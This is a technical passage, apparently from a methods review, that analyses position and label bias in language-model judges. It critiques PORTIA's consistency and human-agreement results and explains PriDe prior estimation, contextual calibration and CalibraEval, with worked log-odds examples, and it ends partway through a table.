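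Splitting the answers changes the prompt, and that alone could change the verdict, even though Li and colleagues switched off random sampling so that an identical prompt would return the same verdict. Judges are sensitive to even smaller changes. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that differed only in wording, and repeated each instruction to measure the judge's own noise. Rewording lowered agreement by 4.5 points more than repetition did when the judges chose between two MT-Bench answers, and by 18.1 points more when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The effect on choices is small, and it did not meet the threshold for practical importance once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for the similarity of models from the same company. But those figures are averages over all items, and the effect may be larger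 on the pairs PORTIA has to settle, because the judge has already wavered on them.

The tests lack a control that measures how much coverage two new attempts achieve without splitting. This control would ask the judge about each inconsistent pair again, in both orders, with a reworded prompt and whole answers, and would try a second rewording if the verdicts still differed. Any coverage PORTIA achieves beyond that could then be attributed to splitting and alignment.

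Li and colleagues' ablation, which removed either the length cut or the overlap cut, cannot replace this control, because removing a cut also removes an attempt. In the ablation, both cuts contributed, and the overlap cut mattered more for ratings. But with c = 0.39, a judge would settle 39% of the pairs in one attempt and about 62% in two, so each cut would look useful even if its only effect were to add an attempt.

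The test closest to the control is by Wang and colleagues, who kept the answers whole but asked ChatGPT to explain before giving its verdict, and combined three samples. The table compares the share of inconsistent pairs in their test and in PORTIA's, both of which used the same version of the model.

| Method | Form | Inconsistent before | Inconsistent after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first, three samples | Scores | 82.5% | 35.0% | 58% |
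| PORTIA | Scores | 60.8% | 45.2% | 26% |
| Explanation first, three samples | Direct choice | 50.0% | 42.5% | 15% |
| PORTIA | Direct choice | 21.9% | 11.4% | 48% |

The two studies used different answers, so their scores don't rank the methods. But the scores show that a judge can become much more consistent without any splitting. PORTIA's scoring prompt has the judge give the scores before the explanation, the order Wang and colleagues advise against. Its prompt for direct choice already has the judge explain first, and PORTIA does better with that prompt.

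The results by answer length also leave the role of alignment unclear. GPT-3.5's fixed coverage was 51% when the two answers differed by less than 300 characters, and 70% when they differed by 1,200 to 1,500. If aligning similar passages accounted for most of the improvement, answers of similar length should benefit at least as much. A large difference in length may lead the judge to clearly prefer one answer, which would make it more likely to reach a consistent verdict on a new attempt.

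### Consistent verdicts that splitting may break

If PORTIA left the originally consistent pairs alone, the new consistency rate would follow from the old one and the fixed coverage. GPT-3.5 with scores was consistent on 39.22% of pairs and inconsistent on 60.78%, and PORTIA settled 42.06% of the latter. That gives

39.22 + 0.4206 × 60.78 = 64.8

The reported rate is 54.84%, ten points lower. The next table repeats this calculation, which is again not in the paper, for several judges.

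| Judge and form | Before | Fixed coverage | Implied after | Reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, scores | 39.22 | 42.06 | 64.8 | 54.84 |
| ChatGLM2, direct choice | 38.44 | 56.09 | 73.0 | 61.72 |
| GPT-4, direct choice | 93.44 | 80.99 | 98.8 | 97.03 |
| GPT-4, rating | 61.50 | 36.09 | 75.4 | 63.50 |
| GPT-4o, rating | 34.5 | 27.4 | 52.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2, direct choice | 36.41 | 22.51 | 50.7 | 68.75 |

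Excluding Llama 2, the reported rate is below the implied one in all 15 combinations of the main test, by 0.6 to 11.9 points. The natural explanation is that some verdicts were consistent when the judge saw whole answers but became inconsistent when it saw split ones. PORTIA's published pseudocode allows this, because it starts with the split prompt and never uses the verdicts on the whole answers. For GPT-3.5 with scores, the gap would mean that about a quarter of the originally consistent pairs became inconsistent.

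Averaging may account for some of the gap. All these figures are means over eight pairings, and the implied rate is too high if PORTIA had its lowest coverage on the pairings with the most inconsistent verdicts. But to explain the whole gap for GPT-3.5, the pairings would have to differ enormously, with something like four at 29% inconsistent verdicts and 74% coverage, and four at 92% inconsistent verdicts and 11% coverage. The Llama 2 results are a reason for caution, because the reported rate is 18 points above the implied one. Broken verdicts can't produce that, so either averaging can have large effects or one of the figures is wrong.

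If splitting does break consistent verdicts, a user can avoid the problem by first judging the whole answers in both orders and using PORTIA only when the verdicts conflict. This keeps every consistent verdict, but a conflicting pair takes four to six calls.

### The human study

Li and colleagues also compared the judges with five human experts, two from industry and three from universities, none of whom was an author of the paper. The experts compared GPT-3.5's and Claude-v1's answers to 80 questions without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided each question. The table shows on how many questions each judge agreed with the experts' majority.

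| Judge | Before PORTIA | After PORTIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44 | 51 |
| Qwen | 28 | 28 |
| ChatGLM2 | 13 | 14 |
| Claude 2 | 5 | 38 |

This is the basis for the claim that GPT-3.5 with PORTIA can surpass GPT-4 without PORTIA. The difference is three questions out of 80 (51 against 48), which is well within chance.

A bigger problem is that the study seems to count a pair as disagreement whenever the judge contradicts itself. When Li and colleagues measure agreement with GPT-4 instead of people, they count a pair as agreement only if the verdicts are consistent and identical. They don't repeat this rule for the human study, but Claude 2's score of 5 out of 80 is hard to explain without it. Someone who picked between the two answers at random would match the experts on more than 30 questions. Most of Claude 2's verdicts must have conflicted and been counted as wrong.

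Under this rule, any method that settles conflicting verdicts raises the score, even if it settles them at random. On this pairing, PORTIA seems to have settled 10 of GPT-3.5's 15 inconsistent pairs. Settling those ten by coin toss would have added about five agreements with the experts, for a total of 49, which is more than GPT-4's 48. PORTIA added seven. If it changed nothing else, seven of the ten settled verdicts matched the experts, a rate similar to the 44 of 65 for verdicts that were consistent from the start. This is evidence in PORTIA's favor, but ten coin tosses would produce at least seven matches about one time in six.

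A fairer score would count each unsettled pair as half a point, since a coin toss would earn that much on average. GPT-3.5 would then rise from 51.5 to 53.5 out of 80, a gain of two questions instead of seven.

The results for Qwen and ChatGLM2 are more worrying. Across all pairings, PORTIA raised their consistency on direct choice by 15 and 23 points, respectively. If the gains on this pairing were similar, at least a dozen verdicts became consistent for each judge, and about half of them would have been new agreements if the verdicts were random. Qwen gained no agreements and ChatGLM2 gained one. Either this pairing was unusual, or PORTIA made many verdicts consistent but wrong and changed some correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

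Li and colleagues argue against the usual alternative, which is to call every conflicting pair a tie. Their experts saw a tie in only 11.25% of cases, but this rule would turn 63.59% of Llama 2's comparisons into ties. They also found no significant relation between the pairs that judges scored inconsistently and the pairs that people called ties (p = 0.73). They conclude that inconsistency often hides a real difference in quality, so resolving it is better than declaring a tie.

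The first part of this is convincing for a judge as unreliable as Llama 2, but the statistical test is less convincing. With nine ties among 80 questions and 15 inconsistent pairs for GPT-3.5, fewer than two pairs would be both by chance, and a test on such small numbers can miss even a strong relation. The tie rule can also help. Soumik applied it to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and found 4.7 points more agreement with human labels, although the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even if most conflicting pairs do hide a real difference, it remains to be shown that PORTIA finds the right winner.

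### What PORTIA costs

Li and colleagues report that PORTIA costs 1.68 times as much as a plain judgment, while Wang and colleagues' method, balanced position calibration with several samples, costs 3.29 times as much. They also report that PORTIA agrees with people more often, at 65.0% against 62.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and 63.8% against 58.7% with GPT-3.5.

Neither comparison is like for like, because the figures for the older method are those Wang and colleagues published, which come from different answers (ChatGPT against Vicuna-13B) and three different annotators. Even before PORTIA was applied, GPT-4 agreed with people on 60.0% of questions in the new study, compared with 52.7% for the plain method in the old one. That difference accounts for most of PORTIA's apparent lead over that plain method.

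The costs also seem to have different baselines. Wang and colleagues measure theirs against a single call per pair. PORTIA makes at least two calls, each with a slightly longer prompt than usual, so it must cost more than 1.68 times as much as one call. The 1.68 figure makes sense only if the baseline already includes both orders. In that case PORTIA costs about as much as 3.4 single calls, roughly the same as the method it is meant to be cheaper than.

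The paper also claims that GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agrees with GPT-4 in 88% of cases at a tenth of the price. Li and colleagues give $2.85 per thousand comparisons for GPT-3.5 and $29.78 for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-4 in 82.5% of cases without PORTIA, so most of the saving comes from using a cheaper judge. The comparison leaves out every pair on which GPT-4 was inconsistent, which are probably the hard ones.

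### A consistent verdict can be wrong

In the log-odds model used earlier, with a preference s for answer X and a position term b, the judge picks X in both orders exactly when s is larger than the absolute value of b. A consistent verdict therefore proves that the judge's preference outweighs its position bias on this pair and with this prompt, but not that the preference has anything to do with quality.

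A new prompt can therefore make a verdict consistent either by reducing the position bias b or by changing the judge's preference s between the answers. With s = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. If splitting reduces b to 0.3, X wins in both orders, which is the intended correction. If splitting leaves b at 1 but shifts s to −1.5, Y wins in both orders. Fixed coverage counts both results as successes, as well as pairs the judge calls a tie in both orders. Zarei and colleagues avoid this last ambiguity by reporting separately how often a judge reverses its verdict, names the same winner in both orders, or declares a tie in both.

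A rule that always picks the longer answer, whatever the answers say, is perfectly consistent. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable comparisons from MT-Bench, so this rule would agree with them about that often. Real judges have similar preferences. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Swapping the answers doesn't reveal this bias, because the formatting moves with the answer. On identical answers, the same five judges showed almost no preference for either position.

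*TransEvalnia* offers a more direct test of whether interleaving makes verdicts better or only steadier. *TransEvalnia* (2025) is a system for judging translations, and one of its variants interleaves material from the two candidates, much as PORTIA does. This variant was the least sensitive to order in 10 of 14 cases. On a set of 47 difficult translations from English to Japanese, its accuracy compares as follows with that of a single-step judgment:

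| Judge | Method | One order | Other order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Single step | 43% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | Interleaved | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen | Single step | 49% | 57% | 53% |
| Qwen | Interleaved | 36% | 47% | 41% |

For Claude Sonnet, interleaving removed a 31-point difference between the two orders without changing the average accuracy. This still helps a tester who uses only one order, because they no longer risk choosing the less accurate one. Qwen's verdicts got worse with interleaving. These figures are rough because they come from only 47 items, but they provide no evidence that interleaving improves the judgment itself.

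### Independent tests

No independent team appears to have repeated PORTIA's consistency tests, either on the original judges or on judges from 2025 and 2026. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (2024) used PORTIA as a baseline, but it cut the answers into fixed-length chunks instead of searching for matching passages, so it cannot test whether aligning passages works.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) compares PORTIA with balanced position calibration on calibration error, the gap between a judge's probabilities and the observed frequencies. Across four datasets with four comparisons each, PORTIA had the lower error in 7 comparisons and the higher error in 9, including all four on MT-Bench. A method can improve consistency without improving calibration, so these results do not refute Li and colleagues, but they suggest that splitting has no general advantage over averaging the two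 orders.

Splitting may do little for the best current judges on ordinary comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro flips on so few MT-Bench pairs that splitting, at PORTIA's average coverage, would settle only about two pairs in a hundred, and it might make the verdicts on others worse. The near-identical summaries that Zarei and colleagues used are more promising, because judges flip on them far more often and two summaries of the same article should be easy to align. But the correct verdict is also hard to determine for such similar texts, so a test of PORTIA on them would need human judgments as well as a consistency rate.

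## How a label prior is estimated from a few swapped samples

Unlike splitting, which changes what the judge reads, prior estimation leaves the prompt unchanged and corrects the judge's output probabilities. It estimates the label prior, which is the probability the judge would give each label if the answers carried no information.

The best-known method of this kind is PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) designed it for multiple-choice tests in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. (A different team, whose first author is also called Zheng, created MT-Bench.) Other researchers later applied PriDe to LLM judges. A judge choosing between "A" and "B" is answering a multiple-choice question with two options, so the same mathematics applies. PriDe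 saves less computation here because two options have only two possible orders.

### The evidence for label bias

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 and models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects and ARC-Challenge has school science questions, both with four options per question, while CommonsenseQA has five. In their simplest test, they moved every correct answer to the same position and scored each model again. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in percent.

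| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B normally scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 but outscores it when every correct answer is at A. The preferred position varies by model, with Llama-30B leaning toward A and Falcon-40B-Instruct toward D. Even models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, lean toward different positions.

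Moving an answer changes both its position and its label, so this test cannot show which of the two matters. Two further experiments were designed to separate them. In the first, the labels appeared in a shuffled order such as B, D, A, C, so any label could appear in any position. GPT-3.5's RStd on MMLU, the spread of its recalls across the options, fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points. In the second, the options had no labels and the model had to give the text of its choice, and RStd fell to 1.0. Averaged over the 20 models, removing the labels lowered RStd by 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. The effect held for most models on two-option questions, the form closest to judging.

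Zheng, Zhou and colleagues conclude that label bias is the main cause, and that position bias exists but is irregular. One of the exceptions is Llama-2-13B, whose RStd on MMLU rose from 7.5 to 9.6 without labels, perhaps because its two biases had partly cancelled each other. Simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce GPT-3.5's bias. Its RStd was 3.8 with digits as labels, 6.8 with lowercase letters, 6.1 with an instruction to treat the options fairly and 4.5 when it reasoned step by step.

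The experiment without labels is weakened by the fact that removing them also changes how the model answers. Open models had no letter to predict, so they were scored on the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in RStd may come from this change. Removing labels also lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 7.0 points on average, so the paper advises against it. But this applies only to prompts without worked examples. With five worked examples, removing the labels raised average accuracy on all three benchmarks, and on CommonsenseQA it raised accuracy for all 20 models.

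More recent work supports the idea more. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put the same dash in front of every option, had 13 newer open models write out their answer in full, and matched the text to the nearest option. Compared with ordinary letters, the variance in accuracy as the correct answer moved fell to about a third, with little loss of accuracy. Not all of this drop comes from removing label bias, because on most of their benchmarks they also moved the correct answers in the worked examples, which let a model score well by copying the pattern. Some models got more than 95% right that way on questions made of random words. Dashes and full-text answers make the copying harder. The method is also awkward for a judge, which would have to write out a whole chatbot answer to name its choice.

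It is less clear whether labels matter more than places in judging. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer in every order, then changed only the labels or only the order. On JudgeBench, the model was consistent on 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed and on 45.5% when only the order did. Order mattered more on six of their seven benchmarks. The training may have removed one bias more thoroughly than the other, so these results are little evidence about an untrained judge, but they are a reason not to assume the 2023 conclusion holds for judging. PriDe doesn't depend on which bias is larger, because it removes both at once.

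### The model and its assumptions

PriDe rests on one equation:

observed probability of a label ∝ label prior × belief in the option that carries the label

The sign ∝ means that we multiply the two numbers for each label and then rescale the products to sum to one. The method aims to estimate the belief, which is the probability the model would give each option based on its content alone.

The equation assumes that label and content act independently, so a preference for label A is equally strong whichever option it is attached to. In log-odds, the bias is then a constant added to the preference based on content, as in the earlier model with s and b.

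It also assumes that the belief does not depend on the order of the options. This fails for an option such as "none of the above", whose meaning changes when it moves, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues left out the 3.2% of MMLU questions whose options refer to one another. Two chatbots' answers seldom refer to each other, but the assumption can still fail when a model judges them. For example, a judge may notice an error more easily if it reads the correct solution before the faulty one.

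So far the prior may differ from question to question. To apply a prior estimated from a few questions to the rest, PriDe has to assume that it is similar across them. This assumption reduces the computation the method needs, but it has the least theoretical support of the method's assumptions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues justify it by observing that Llama-30B leaned toward A and B on all their benchmarks, and GPT-3.5 toward C and B.

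The label prior includes position bias as well as label bias. When "A" always labels the first answer, swapping the texts measures the sum of the two biases (b for the first position plus c for the label A, in the earlier notation). The estimate therefore doesn't apply if the first answer is labeled "B".

### Deriving the estimate

The prior and the belief are mixed together in every observed probability. To separate them, PriDe rotates the options through the labels. With four options, W, X, Y and Z, this takes four prompts:

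| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |
| 4 | Z | W | X | Y |

Every column contains every option exactly once. That is all the derivation needs. Let p_r(i) be the observed probability of label i in prompt r, π(i) the prior of that label, and β(j) the belief in option j. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln p_r(i) = ln π(i) + ln β(option under i in prompt r) − ln Z_r

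Z_r is the number that makes the probabilities in prompt r sum to one. Now add up the equations for one label over all n prompts. The label meets each option once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for every label:

Σ_r ln p_r(i) = n ln π(i) + [Σ_j ln β(j) − Σ_r ln Z_r]

Nothing in the square brackets depends on i. Dividing by n therefore gives ln π(i) plus a constant, and the constant disappears when one converts back to probabilities and rescales:

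π(i) = exp(m_i) / Σ_k exp(m_k), where m_i is the average of ln p_r(i) over the n prompts

The estimated prior for each label is the geometric mean of its probabilities across the prompts, rescaled so that the priors sum to one. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so the questions need no human annotation. Using all n! possible orders would also work, but four options would then require 24 prompts instead of four. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that other sets of four orders gave similar results, as long as each option appeared under each label once.

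The same argument gives the belief if we follow an option through the prompts instead of a label. Each option appears under every label once, so this time the prior terms add up to a constant.

With four options, the model can also be checked against the data. Four prompts give twelve independent probabilities (three each, because each prompt's four probabilities sum to one), while the prior and the belief have only three free numbers each. If label and content did not act independently, those six numbers would usually fit the twelve probabilities badly. With two answers, two prompts give two independent probabilities for two unknowns. The model then fits perfectly whatever the judge does, so a single swapped pair cannot show that the assumptions are wrong.

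### The algorithm

PriDe takes a set of questions, the number of options n and a share α of the questions to sample. It then works as follows:

1. Draw the sample at random.
2. Ask each sampled question in all n rotations, and read off the probability of each label where the answer is due.
3. Compute the prior for each sampled question with the formula above. For the question's final answer, average each option's probability over the rotations and take the highest.
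4. Average the priors of all the sampled questions.
5. Ask each remaining question once, in its original order. Divide each label's probability by the average prior of that label, rescale, and take the highest.

Some models have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space in front of it. An earlier version of the paper describes adding the two tokens' probabilities to get the probability of the letter.

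For the sampled questions, step 3 averages the probabilities themselves, although the model requires averaging their logarithms. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues prove that the ordinary average is a good approximation when the probabilities don't vary much between rotations. When the bias is strong, it understates the preference, as in the earlier calculation with both-order judging. But with only two answers, both averages always give the same winner.

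Step 4 averages probabilities as well. If two sampled pairs have priors for A of 0.71 and 0.95, PriDe uses 0.83, whereas averaging their log-odds would give 0.87.

### The two-answer case

With two answers, X and Y, the estimator reduces to the earlier log-odds calculation for both-order judging, with the prior replacing the position term. Let t be the log-odds of the prior for label A, and let s be the judge's preference for X, also in log-odds. The log-odds of A are t + s when A labels X and t − s when A labels Y, so t is the mean of the two values and s is half their difference.

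Suppose the judge gives label A a probability of 0.80 when answer X comes first and 0.60 when answer Y does. It picks the first answer both times, so its verdict flips. The judge then scores a new pair in one order only and gives A 0.65.

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, with X first | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| A, with Y first | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Prior for A (mean of the two) | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Corrected preference for X (half the difference) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
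| A in the new pair, as observed | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A in the new pair, corrected | 0.43 | −0.28 |

The correction changes the verdict on the new pair from A to B. The label prior alone would give A 0.71, so the judge's 0.65 is weak evidence against A. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.65/0.71 = 0.92 for A and 0.35/0.29 = 1.21 for B. A's corrected probability is then 0.92/(0.92 + 1.21) = 0.43, the same result as subtracting log-odds.

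One can test this correction by swapping the new pair. If the prior is the same for both pairs, A should now get a probability of 0.76, since the log-odds are 0.90 + 0.28. If A gets 0.60 again, as in the sampled pair, the new pair has a different prior, so the correction was too large or too small.

With two answers, PriDe only moves the threshold for choosing A from 0.50 to the prior, which is 0.71 here. Verdicts that gave A a probability between these two values flip to B, and the rest stay the same. A verdict that gave A a probability of 0.95 is still A, but with less confidence.

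### Results on multiple-choice questions

The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, for the 20 models when the prompt contains no worked examples. "Full rotation" means asking every question in all n rotations. A lower RStd is better.

| Benchmark | Full rotation: RStd | Full rotation: accuracy | PriDe, 5% sample: RStd | PriDe, 5% sample: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −8.7 | +4.9 | −7.6 | +1.2 |
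| ARC | −8.6 | +5.7 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −11.2 | +7.9 | −6.9 | +1.7 |

On MMLU, PriDe achieved most of the reduction in RStd with a fraction of the computation, lowering the average from 12.4 to 4.8. Across the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, RStd fell in 56, stayed the same in two, and rose in two. Both increases were with Llama-2-70B, which had little bias to begin with. Its RStd rose from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC. Increases were more common when the prompt included worked examples, which reduce the bias by themselves. With those prompts, PriDe raised RStd on ARC for six of the 20 models, none of which had started above 5.2. When a judge has little overall bias, errors in the estimated prior can be larger than the bias it is meant to remove.

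Full rotation improved accuracy about four times as much as PriDe did, and part of PriDe's gain comes from the sampled questions, which go through full rotation themselves. On MMLU, with 5% of the questions sampled, the total gain was 1.2 points. The sampled questions gained 4.9 points on average, which contributes 0.2 to the total, so the other 95% must have gained about 1.0 on average. With 40% sampled, the total gain was 2.6 points, of which rotation accounts for 2.0, and the remaining questions again gained about 1.0. The correction itself therefore worked as well with a 5% sample as with a 40% sample, and the larger sample raised accuracy only because more questions went through rotation.

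This agrees with a direct comparison of the priors by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, in which samples of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of MMLU gave nearly the same prior for each model. The estimated priors also tracked the bias measured from the models' recalls, though only moderately for three models, and the scales sometimes differed. But they used 13,592 MMLU questions for most models, so even the 2% sample had about 270, and the test doesn't show that a handful of questions would be enough.

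Priors also transferred between subjects. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated a prior on one of five domains (ARC and the four subject areas of MMLU) and used it on the others. It still reduced the bias, but accuracy dropped slightly when the domains were very different, such as when a prior from the humanities was used on school science. They recommend estimating the prior again when the material changes. This also seems necessary when the prompt changes, because Llama-30B avoided option C when given no worked examples but favoured it when given five.

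PriDe mostly changed low-confidence predictions. On MMLU it changed 4.0% of GPT-3.5's answers. The model had given those answers an average probability of 0.46, compared with 0.86 for all its answers. Full rotation changed 15.1%, including many high-confidence ones. Neither method's changes reliably improve the answers. Of the GPT-3.5 answers that PriDe changed, 41% went from wrong to right, 35% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another. A judge choosing between two answers has only one wrong option, so every changed verdict either corrects an error or introduces one.

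These models all date from 2023. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used PriDe as a baseline for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and measured how often a model gave its most common answer across all 24 orders of four options. PriDe raised this share by 9 to 13 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It raised it by at most half a point on ARC, and the change on a short version of MMLU ranged from −1.9 to +0.6. The benefit was largest on the questions where the models were least sure, as a shifted threshold should produce. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also report higher consistency in 11 of 12 tests on judging.

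### Cost compared with both-order judging

If PriDe samples a share α of the questions, it uses an average of 1 + α(n − 1) calls per question, compared with n for full rotation. With two answers, full rotation means judging them in both orders.

| Options | Calls with full rotation | Calls with PriDe, 5% sample | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.15 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.20 | 76% |

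PriDe can therefore never save more than half the calls needed to judge every pair in both orders, however small the sample. But judging both orders measures the bias on each pair separately, so it still works if the prior varies between pairs, and it shows which verdicts flip. For each pair outside the sample, PriDe returns one corrected verdict and doesn't show whether the correction suited that pair.

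The saving also shrinks on small test sets. With 80 pairs, one for each MT-Bench question, a 5% sample is four pairs. If the prior's log-odds vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, an average over four pairs will typically be off by about 0.5, enough to move a threshold of 0.71 to 0.60 or 0.80. An average over 50 pairs would typically be off by about 0.14, but sampling 50 of 80 pairs takes 1.63 calls per pair and saves only 19% of the calls. PriDe makes more sense for judging 100,000 similar pairs with one fixed prompt, where a sample of 500 brings the total to 100,500 calls instead of 200,000.

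### Judges that hide their probabilities

PriDe works by dividing probabilities, so it needs more than the letter the judge chose, even for pairs judged only once. GPT-3.5 did not provide probabilities in 2023, so Zheng, Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used each letter's share as an estimate of its probability.

For a judge, this sampling cancels the saving. With a 5% sample, PriDe would need 105 sampled verdicts per pair, while both-order judging can use just two. The difference in cost is smaller if the provider charges for the prompt once and returns many samples, but the estimates are still rough. With 100 samples, the estimate of a true probability of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.05, so pairs near the threshold can fall on either side of it. When all 100 samples agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so the tester has to add a small count to both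 letters before computing the prior.

Sampling helps with judges that write an explanation first, because their letter probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. The prior is calculated from logarithms, so small changes in such extreme values can affect it a lot. If A gets 0.999 in one order and 0.60 in the other, the estimated prior for A is 0.97, but changing 0.999 to 0.99 would lower it to 0.92. A hundred separate answers, each with its own explanation, give a steadier estimate of the judge's preference for a letter. Without them, PriDe is better suited to a judge that gives its letter immediately, as the open models did in the original tests.

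## Learned corrections, and how prior estimation does on LLM judges

PriDe works only if the tester swaps the answers in a sample of pairs and the judge's bias multiplies its belief by the same factor on every pair. Two older methods avoid the swapping by estimating the prior from prompts that contain no real answers. CalibraEval, a later method designed for LLM judges, keeps the swaps but replaces the multiplication with a curve learned from the data.

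### Priors from empty and random inputs

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed contextual calibration for GPT-3, which classified texts using a few worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy depended heavily on those examples. For a small version of GPT-3, reordering the same four film reviews could move accuracy from 54% to 93%. The cause was often a bias toward one label. With one prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive, but requiring a probability of 0.68 for "Positive" instead of 0.50 would have raised its accuracy to 94%.

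Zhao and colleagues measured the model's bias without labelled data by putting "N/A" where the review should be. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 0.50, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618. They then divided each label's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A", as PriDe does with its prior, so a review counts as positive only if "Positive" gets more than 0.618. In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities from three inputs ("N/A", an empty string and a mask marker), and accuracy rose by up to 30 points.

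But "N/A" can introduce its own bias. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that calibrating with "N/A" pushed GPT-J, a small open model, toward the positive label on sentiment tasks. On three collections of tweets, contextual calibration without worked examples lowered GPT-J's average F1 score, a measure that weights all classes equally, from 56.0 to 30.9.

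Their alternative, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, using as many words as the average text contains. It averages the model's label probabilities over 20 such inputs and divides the model's predictions by that average. The words come from the task's texts because the topic alone can bias the model. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the dataset. On the three collections of tweets, the method raised the F1 score to 65.9.

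Both methods assume that an input without content is neutral to the model. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can fail when a prompt contains two texts. One task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the sentence and the question, the model favored "entailment", the label for a sentence that answers the question, apparently because the two inputs matched. Using random words instead did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such words can form accidental connections with each other and with the worked examples.

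A judge's prompt has the same difficulty, since it contains a question and two answers. Replacing both answers with "N/A" makes them identical, and a judge may treat identical answers differently from two real ones. The five judges in Soumik's test showed almost no preference between identical answers, so a prior estimated that way would have corrected almost nothing. Overestimating the bias does more damage. If a judge's prior for A is 0.71 on real pairs, as in the earlier example, but 0.95 when both answers are "N/A", the threshold for choosing A moves to 0.95 and the judge picks B on nearly every pair, in both orders.

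Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the prior from the real inputs instead. For a judge, this means averaging the probability of A over all the pairs in a test. It takes no extra calls, whereas contextual calibration takes one and domain-context calibration takes 20. The average is a fair estimate only if A is the better answer about half the time. If a new chatbot's answers always come first and are better on 70% of pairs, the average reflects the chatbot's quality as well as the judge's bias, so the correction removes part of the chatbot's real advantage. Randomizing the order of the answers avoids this. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on text and image classification, not on judges.

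### How CalibraEval learns a curve

In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the PORTIA team) argue that bias and belief may combine in more complicated ways than the multiplication used in PriDe. They learn a function g that converts the observed probability of A into a corrected one, without specifying how bias and belief combine. They learn g using only the requirement that the judge should choose the same answer however the prompt is arranged, so they need no human labels.

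The method uses three prompts for each sampled pair. The last column of the table gives the log-odds of A in the earlier notation, where s is the judge's preference for X, b is the bias toward the first position, and c is the bias toward the label A.

| Prompt | First place | Second place | Observed probability of A | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | X, as A | Y, as B | p0 | s + b + c |
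| Places swapped | Y, as B | X, as A | p1 | s − b + c |
| Answers swapped | Y, as A | X, as B | p2 | −s + b + c |

The paper calls the last prompt a label swap, but it is the ordinary swap, because X has changed both its label and its place. If the log-odds added up like this, the three prompts would determine all three numbers, including b and c separately. PriDe uses only the default prompt and the ordinary swap, which give the sum b + c.

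CalibraEval chooses the curve that minimises this loss, summed over the sampled pairs:

[g(p0) + g(p2) − 1]² + [g(p0) − g(p1)]² − λ[g(p0) − g(p2)]²

The first term is zero when the corrected probabilities for X agree across the ordinary swap. A labels X in the default prompt and Y after the swap, so the two corrected probabilities of A should sum to one. The middle term compares the two prompts in which A labels X, and it is zero if moving X and its label to the other position leaves the corrected probability unchanged.

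A curve that is flat at 0.5 would make both of these terms zero while saying nothing about the answers. The last term prevents this by rewarding a difference between g(p0) and g(p2), with a weight λ that Li, Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose the judge gives A probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in the three prompts:

| Curve | g(0.80) | g(0.70) | g(0.60) | Ordinary swap | Place swap | Spread | Loss |
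|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
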